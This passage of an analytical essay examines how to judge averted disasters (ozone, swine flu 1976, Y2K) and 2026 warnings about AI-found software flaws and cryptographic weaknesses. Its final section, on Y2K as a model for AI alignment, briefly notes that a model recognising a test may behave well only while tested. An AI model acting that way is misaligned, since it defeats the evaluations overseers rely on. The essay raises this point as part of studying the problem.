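|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | 80% | $2,400 billion | 4% |
| Second $100 billion | 8% | $240 billion | 42% |
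| Third $100 billion | 2% | $60 billion | None |

The last $100 billion would lose money even if the disaster were certain, because it prevents only $60 billion of damage. So someone who defends the whole programme and someone who calls the final year's spending a waste may both be right. The same caution applies to Healy and Malhotra's $15, which is an average. They point out that the best unfunded project would probably save somewhat less.

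### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs break down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, and later amendments ended most production.

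Severe worldwide ozone loss never came. There is no unprotected country to use as a comparison, because the whole world shares one atmosphere. But the chemistry is well understood, so scientists can calculate what would have happened without protection. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer...*, did this with a computer model in which chemistry, temperature and wind affect one another. They simulated the real past, the expected future and a world with chlorine fixed at its 1960 level. They also simulated a "world avoided", in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year from 1974.

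In that world, 17 per cent of the ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. Heavy losses around both poles lasted all year, replacing the seasonal hole that now opens over Antarctica. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern mid-latitudes.

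There are good reasons to trust the chemistry. The model reproduces past measurements of ozone and chlorine well, although it gives slightly too much ozone, and a simpler, very different model gave similar results for the world avoided. The early warnings were also roughly right. In 1979 scientists predicted an ozone loss of 15 to 18 per cent if CFCs added 5.5 to 7 parts per billion of chlorine to the stratosphere. The 2009 simulation reached 17 per cent at a total of about 9 parts per billion, so the old forecast was slightly too pessimistic.

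The assumption about growth is weaker. Growth of 3 per cent a year multiplies annual CFC production by about 15 over 91 years, even though it looks cautious beside the 12 to 17 per cent a year seen before 1974. Newman and colleagues accept that nobody can know how high the concentrations would have gone. Production only quadruples by 2020, so the estimate of 17 per cent ozone loss by that year is much safer than the estimate of 67 per cent by 2065.

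The scenario also assumes that nobody ever discovered the danger, so it measures the value of the warning and everything that followed from it, not just the treaty. Without a treaty, some companies might have stopped making CFCs anyway, and governments would surely have acted before the tropical ozone vanished. Even so, the case that the Protocol prevented serious harm is very strong. No one could build an equivalent model for Y2K, because no equations describe how thousands of organisations cope when their invoices are wrong.

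### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a flu virus from Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, that resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that it had spread to more than 200 recruits. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider account of what followed. David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar helped run the vaccination programme.

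The case for acting quickly was reasonable. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once scientists had found a new strain early enough to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised chicken eggs and had just finished the year's production. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did then, they could not start again for several months. In March President Ford announced a $137 million plan to vaccinate the whole population.

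The programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but no epidemic came. Doctors then found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The excess led officials to suspend vaccination on 16 December, and in February the new health secretary dismissed Sencer. Sencer and Millar say it remains unclear whether any of the many suspected triggers causes the syndrome, but they were defending their own programme.

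The vaccine does not explain why swine flu did not spread, because health workers had searched the communities around Fort Dix early in the year and found no other cases, months before the public vaccination campaign began. *Transmissibility of Swine Flu at Fort Dix, 1976* (Lessler, Cummings and colleagues, 2007) describes the outbreak as a rare example of a flu virus that passed between people but failed to spread widely. The officials were wrong about the outcome, but their warning was consistent with how such viruses usually behave.

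A better test is whether the decision made sense given the odds. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts and used a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic, which could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took preventive measures. A $137 million programme breaks even against a $6 billion loss if the chance of an epidemic is 2.3 per cent and the vaccine prevents all the loss, or 4.6 per cent if it prevents half. On those figures, some kind of programme was clearly worthwhile.

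However, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everybody would not bring the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was justifiable if more than 59 per cent of them accepted it. The first doses were therefore worth paying for, but the last ones probably were not. Sencer and Millar object that doctors now think young children spread flu very effectively, so vaccinating them may protect others. This is a fair criticism of the age limit, but a weaker defence of the actual programme, which reached only about a fifth of the population before it stopped.

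Their article appeared at the end of September 1976, six months after the decision. In March, Sencer had described a pandemic as a strong possibility and declined to estimate its probability. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report in *Reflections*, a chapter of their official review of the affair, how one member of the advisory committee explained the committee's reasoning.

| | Epidemic | No epidemic |
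|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate | Public health protected | Public health protected |
| Do not vaccinate | Avoidable harm | Public health protected |

Only one of the four boxes contains harm, and vaccination avoids it. But by this reasoning, vaccination would be right however unlikely the epidemic was. The reasoning also leaves out any harm from the vaccine, which belongs in the top right box. Almost every expert Sencer consulted thought there would probably be no epidemic, so that box needed the most careful examination.

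Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject it. The roosters made the first decision urgent, but the second could have waited for a trigger that everyone understood, such as another outbreak of a given size. One member of the advisory committee had proposed stockpiling the vaccine at the time. In a later interview with WNYC Studios, Fineberg compared making the vaccine to buying insurance.

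Sencer and Millar reply that once the virus had spread, it would have outrun any vaccination campaign. Some sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and completed a campaign within two months of a second outbreak. That looks optimistic, since vaccinating 200 million people at the actual campaign's pace would have taken about 44 weeks. But people would have moved faster in a visible epidemic, and two months might have been enough to vaccinate those most at risk. Making the vaccine was therefore a good decision. Giving it to healthy people before a second outbreak was much harder to justify, and even Sencer and Millar call that decision "worthy of serious question and debate".

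Neustadt and Fineberg also recommend asking the question a committee member had put to Sencer: what evidence would make us change course, and to what? Ford's government had not answered it in March. By July the virus had not reappeared, but an epidemic was still possible, which was all anyone had claimed, so Ford had no agreed reason to stop.

### Near misses

People also learn the wrong lesson from near misses, events in which chance helped prevent a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, they gave two groups the same data on past failures but told only one group about a near miss. That group felt the risk was lower, although the near miss gave them no good reason to calculate a lower risk.

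In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as one that almost happened took more.

Y2K had a few near misses. The wind-shear warning system, for example, failed, but the weather was good and the failure did no damage. An investigator who records only damage would count that night as a success for the system. It would be better to record the failure and what would have happened in a storm.

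### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians may gain little from preventing a disaster that nobody sees. Healy and Malhotra tested this with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties. When federal disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. On average, winning one vote took about $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain. Over roughly the same period, the government's average annual spending was about $3 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

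Voters cannot see the damage that preparedness prevented, but this is at most part of the reason they do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief that went to public bodies, for work such as clearing debris, won no votes, although its results were easy to see. Voters may notice a cheque more than a public service.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters do not care about prevention. Its surveys covered 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Governors gained 3.3 times as much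 support from raising spending on prevention as from raising it on relief.

Survey respondents don't have to act on their answers, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters approved 82 per cent of state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects. Only 11 referendums were on prevention, so the difference means little, but voters do not generally reject prevention.

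The two studies are compatible. The survey and the referendums asked voters directly about prevention, but most people in an ordinary election have probably never heard that somebody strengthened a flood wall. If so, officials who want credit for prevention should publicise it before the disaster and publish an evaluation afterwards.

### Warnings that no result can contradict

People who give warnings can also treat any outcome as evidence that they were right. Before the rollover, a consultant could say that failures would prove Y2K was dangerous, while a quiet night would prove that the repairs had worked. Either conclusion may be true, but both outcomes can't make the warning more likely to be correct. If failures would raise the consultant's confidence in it, a quiet night should lower that confidence, at least slightly.

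If one result would strengthen a belief, the opposite result has to weaken it, even if only slightly. In the earlier example, the probability that the threat was serious started at 50 per cent. Trouble among those who prepared was 10 per cent likely if the threat was serious and 2 per cent likely if it was not, so seeing trouble would have raised that probability to 83 per cent. Seeing no trouble lowered it to 48 per cent. The overall chance was 6 per cent for trouble and 94 per cent for no trouble. Weighted by those chances, the two revised probabilities average to the original 50 per cent.

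Sceptics can make the same mistake by treating the absence of disaster as proof of a hoax and every failure as an ordinary bug. Quiggin was in a better position than most sceptics because he had published his doubts beforehand, so a serious breakdown would have embarrassed him.

A useful warning includes a result that would count against it. For Y2K, a consultant could have predicted that at least 20 per cent of a company's unrepaired programs would give wrong answers when staff set the clock forward, and the company could have tested a random sample within a week. If only 1 per cent had failed, the consultant would have been wrong about that company, whatever happened later elsewhere.

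Where no such test exists, a forecaster's record over many warnings is the next best evidence. A single warning of a 10 per cent chance proves almost nothing if the disaster doesn't happen. Even if every estimate was right, 20 independent warnings of this kind would all pass without a disaster about 12 per cent of the time. With 50 warnings, that chance falls to about half of 1 per cent, so if no disaster happens, the forecaster has very probably been exaggerating. But this works only if each forecast already allowed for the precautions people were going to take. If people read "10 per cent" and then acted to prevent the disaster, the forecaster may have been right all 50 times.

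## Judging the 2026 warnings about AI-found flaws

In 2026, some people who warned about AI-found flaws said only that harm could follow, a claim that no outcome can disprove. Others made predictions with a rough date.

### What people predicted

In its 7 April announcement, Anthropic said it expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely. American Banker's *Why Anthropic met with bank CEOs about AI security risks* quotes the company as saying the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

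On the same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large American banks to a meeting at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the possible risks and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The meeting was less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the executives were already in Washington for another event.

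Britain's NCSC made a firmer prediction in its "patch wave" post of 1 May. Ollie Whitehouse expected AI to cause a "forced correction" of technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when suppliers put off improving their products. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting this in all types of software, commercial and open-source.

*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026) predicts a return to the early 2000s, when worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer) repeatedly disrupted the internet. In January 2003 the SQL Slammer worm infected nearly every vulnerable machine within about ten minutes, and the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week. Society did not break down, though he cites an estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion of losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004.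 These attacks are a useful precedent because they had human authors and no date known in advance.

Two more warnings came in November. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and that "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". Hendrix and Faler take the quotation from a 14 November report in The Express. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

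| Date | Source | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Similar models will soon spread | Correct |
| 7 April | Anthropic | The harm could be severe | No result could contradict it |
| 7 April | Treasury and Federal Reserve | Banks should take precautions | Advice, so judge it by the odds at the time |
| 1 May | NCSC | A rush of updates in all types of software | Largely correct |
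| 15 July | Healey | Widespread flaws will again cause most incidents | Too early to tell |
| 14 November | Jason Clinton | Too little time to patch critical infrastructure | Due in spring 2027 |
| November | NCSC | AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years | Due in November 2028 |

The last two claims need clearer terms. Some power company will certainly have an unpatched computer next spring, so Clinton's claim will be trivially true unless he specifies which systems he means and how much damage he expects. "AI-powered" could cover anything from an attack that AI agents carry out alone to one in which a criminal used a chatbot to write an email.

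### What the sceptics said

Nitin Raina, chief information security officer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, told American Banker that Mythos was "a product launch, not a singular event". He expected many similar models from other companies and open-source developers, and recommended "heightened focus, not alarm". Anthropic made much the same forecast about how the technology would spread, and the catalogue supports it. Researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI, but only about 0.5 per cent of the entries credit Anthropic, according to Cornelißen.

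Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at TD Securities, did not think a systemic crisis was imminent, since regulators were making sure that big banks prepared. But he thought an attack that cut customers off from their money could quickly become a systemic threat.

Anthropic sells the models that find and repair the flaws, so an alarming description of the danger also advertises its product. Gartner had a similar conflict of interest over Y2K. Withholding Mythos from general sale cost Anthropic some revenue but also made the model seem more powerful, so the decision does not settle whether the warning was marketing. Checking the reported flaws is more useful. Outside reviewers confirmed most of the flaws they examined, although curl's maintainers were much less impressed.

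Other critics objected to the language. Hendrix and Faler counted at least 25 names for the flood of flaws, including "Bugmageddon" and "Patchpocalypse". At the Black Hat security conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief at CISA, recalled a presenter who wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was inaccurate. Cerkovnik said that a silly name makes it harder to act on a serious threat, especially if the name makes the problem sound unsolvable. Y2K partly supports her view, since forecasts of social breakdown made it easier to dismiss the ordinary failures that repairs had prevented.

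Warnings also increase the legal risk of ignoring a threat. TJ Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, advised banks to treat the April meeting as "a legal trigger" and to document a response from the board immediately. Marlin said a bank that knew of the risk and had no record of acting on it would be in the most dangerous position. Quiggin blamed the same pressure for overspending on Y2K. A bank may now buy protection mainly to show that it acted, in which case its spending would be weak evidence of the threat's size.

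### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of catalogued flaws and that this share has remained stable, Cornelißen reports. Sceptics can fairly point out that the other 98.6 per cent have done no known harm. But the total has more than doubled, so a stable share means more exploited flaws:

- 2025: 1.4 per cent of 48,150 is about 670.
- 2026, up to 13 November: 1.4 per cent of 100,222 is about 1,400.

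The share would have had to fall to about 0.7 per cent to keep the number at 670.

The figure of 1,400 may be too high. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, shows 674 additions in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace the year would end with about 1,000, though additions may have sped up in the autumn, as discoveries did. The site also advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. More organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, which raises the number of published flaws even if attacks don't change, and an old flaw counts in the year a catalogue first lists it.

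Neither count measures harm. The SQL Slammer worm, for example, did all its damage through one flaw. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), an analysis for Microsoft, found that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws.

VulnCheck's research in July found that attackers had exploited just 1 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). A VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. The exploited share was no larger than usual, but it may rise because most of these flaws were only months old. The figure can also miss flaws that criminals find with AI. Researchers usually report the flaws they find this way and may mention the AI, while criminals keep quiet. If defenders later discover an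 attack, they may have no way of knowing that AI was involved.

Cisco's research group Talos subtitled its third-quarter review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation", which fits these figures. The subtitle fits OpenEMR much less well. OpenEMR is a free medical records system that an estimated 100,000 providers use, and catalogues published more than 100 flaws in the software in November. VulnCheck, which had published many of them, set up unpatched copies as decoys in seven countries.

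Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers exploited five of the flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, two of them from earlier in the year. Attackers stole database passwords and installed back doors. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, so there may have been few attackers. Baines also does not say whether AI found the flaws or helped to exploit them. But none of the eight was on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so an agency that relied on that list alone would have underestimated the danger.

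The amount of public exploit code is a worse measure of the threat. VulnCheck had reviewed 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August and was on course to review about 40 per cent more than in 2025. But Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common and that many of the postings contain no exploit code.

### How quickly attacks follow

Healey writes that the gap between disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack shrank from 10 months to 3 hours in five years, while organisations take an average of 243 days to install a patch. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The other 29 per cent began later, so three hours may be typical but does not apply to every exploited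 flaw.

Nicole Perlroth's claim that attacks now come an average of seven days before the fix can be consistent with both figures, though it seems to conflict with them. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws three days after the fix and a tenth 97 days before its fix. The average is then seven days before the fix, although patching within two days would have prevented nine of the ten attacks. To decide how fast to patch, an organisation needs to know how many attacks came before the fix and how many came after, which the average does not show.

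### Whether the wave has peaked

The Register reported in November that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. He was more cautious in his own words, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). The lead developer of the part of Linux that lets small programs run safely inside the system's core had told him that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true". He thought most other parts had not reached that point, but that this might be starting to change.

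The first test version of the next Linux release was already the largest ever. In the same week another Linux developer, Lorenzo Stoakes, gave up some of his reviewing because AI-generated changes had grown from one a week to half of what he saw. Microsoft's monthly fixes also rose from 206 in June to 974 in September and about 1,400 in October.

The wave of reports could still plausibly peak first in well-run projects. An old program contains a limited number of flaws, and each repair reduces that number unless it introduces a new one. But the danger would not necessarily peak at the same time as the reports, because users may take months to install the patches and a better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

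### Groups to compare

A quiet 2027 would show little on its own, so investigators will need to compare groups with different amounts of protection. Even if early access to Mythos prevented a great deal of harm, organisations with and without it might have similar results. Anthropic chose its partners because their software was important, and attackers target the same companies for the same reason. Apple and Microsoft also send their patches to everybody, so the benefits spill over to organisations without early access. Spillover caused the same difficulty in the comparison with Italy.

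The wider access scheme that Anthropic opened in October allows a better comparison. Organisations that apply at the same time but get access at different times are probably fairly similar. An investigator could compare serious break-ins at organisations admitted early with serious break-ins at those still waiting, and compare each organisation with its own earlier record.

Neglected software would be a stronger test. Aas expects attacks to become trivial on projects that cannot or do not audit their code with AI. Healey expects industrial equipment, medical devices and home routers to remain largely outside the protection that AI companies offer. Spillover from repairs elsewhere is much weaker here, because patching Firefox does not fix an abandoned router. If attackers leave such equipment alone through 2027 despite having capable models, the more alarming forecasts will look badly exaggerated.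 If break-ins rise there but fall in well-maintained software, the repairs will deserve much of the credit for the fall.

Aas also suggests watching Firefox and Chrome. He thinks Firefox has probably had more undiscovered flaws because Google spent more on finding them in Chrome, and he expects AI to narrow the gap. Researchers could run the same new model on both browsers every six months and publish how many serious flaws remain.

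### What to record now

Some of the evidence will disappear if nobody collects it. Companies replace old machines and delete their logs, and forecasters remember their forecasts generously. Five kinds of record would settle most of a later dispute:

- **Forecasts.** Somebody should store the original wording, date and conditions of each one.
- **The history of each flaw.** Catalogues should note who or what found it, and when somebody reported it, released the fix and first attacked it.
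- **Installation.** Suppliers should record how many machines had the patch when the first attack came.
- **The definition of "exploited".** For OpenEMR the answer was eight flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue and none in CISA's.
- **The cost of the response.** This includes outages from hurried patches, such as those in November, and money that organisations would have spent anyway.

Decoys are the most valuable source because they show what happens to unrepaired systems. They are the closest equivalent security teams have to the Y2K test of setting a clock forward. If a hospital patched OpenEMR on 8 November and had no break-in, VulnCheck's decoys give a good idea of what it avoided. They are an imperfect guide because a real hospital has other defences and a skilled attacker may recognise a decoy. VulnCheck also sells security data and naturally publicises its most striking results, so a public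 body should run decoys for a fixed selection of programs, including some that have attracted no attention.

### The cryptography warning

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some cryptography that the internet relies on. The two companies made these discoveries independently while testing unreleased models. Because the mathematics itself is at fault, organisations will have to replace the affected methods. The companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers. They say these methods do not share the weaknesses. They did not name any algorithm and are not disclosing how or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

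*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the statement. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum methods themselves. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades because of private disclosures from AI companies, while the government said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". At first, outsiders could not tell whether the two discoveries were connected. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and a US official told reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

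Outsiders cannot check the mathematics. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they do not know which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses reduce the margin of safety or break the methods completely. But they can watch what the companies do. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. This is some evidence that they believe their own warning, although they would have had to pay for the move eventually.

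The best outside confirmation comes from Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use, and was separate from Anthropic's published attack. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. However, the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. If it relied on the NSA's analysis, its confirmation is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

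The move to the new standards began as a precaution against quantum computers powerful enough to break today's encryption, which do not yet exist. The same work now turns out to protect against a different threat, so it could be useful even if those computers never arrive. Whitehouse said that about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption. People with automatic updates will get it without doing anything, which is another example of spillover. The remaining 30 per cent probably involves much of the equipment that is hardest to change. The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, so it evidently did not think the discovery required an emergency programme.

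If the move succeeds, no disaster will follow, and people may again say there was no threat. This time the dispute can be settled, because the old methods will still have the weaknesses. Once important systems have moved, the companies could publish their work and anyone could test it on an old key. The companies should set a publication date now. They could also publish a hash of their sealed findings, a short fingerprint that would later prove they had not altered the document, as long as the hash algorithm is not itself one of the weakened ones.

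### Koppel's analogy with AI safety

Jimmy Koppel, who works on programming tools, wrote *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* as a commentary on Thomas's lecture. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Koppel fears that the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will require countries to cooperate against a catastrophe. He gives humanity an F for its response to COVID-19 in 2020 and sees Y2K as the example to repeat.

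The analogy overstates the danger by treating Y2K as an "inevitable catastrophe" that the repairs averted, since less prepared countries had little trouble. Koppel also repeats Thomas's doubtful claim of 15 reactor shutdowns. Y2K is good evidence that companies and governments can complete a huge technical job on time, but weaker evidence that they can prevent a catastrophe.

Koppel's own explanation of why Y2K went better than COVID-19 contains the main objections to using Y2K as a model for alignment. Y2K had a definite end date. It also had no adversary, so a bank that sent its consultants home did not have to fear a new variant of the bug. An AI developer has no fixed date to work towards, and its competitors gain if it stops to check. Each new model may also bring back problems that the developer had solved in the last one.

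Another difference is that Y2K teams knew before they started that four-digit years would work. They only had to find the dates and pay for the changes, whereas nobody has a comparable repair for an AI model with the wrong aims. AI-found flaws are closer to Y2K in this respect, because a programmer who understands a memory error usually knows how to fix it.

Readers of the post disagreed about which difference mattered most. One emphasised time, because companies had about three years to budget for Y2K, while governments had about three weeks to decide what to do about COVID-19 in March 2020. The same reader suggested that each system had needed only a few days or weeks of work. Another replied with Thomas's account of General Motors in Europe, where Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar and local hotels for its many consultants.

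Another reader thought the decisive factor was that anyone could change a date and see what would happen if they did nothing. This is the hardest part of Y2K to reproduce for alignment. Developers can test a model in a simulated situation, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. Chrysler's clock test worked because the plant's computers could not distinguish a false date from a real one.
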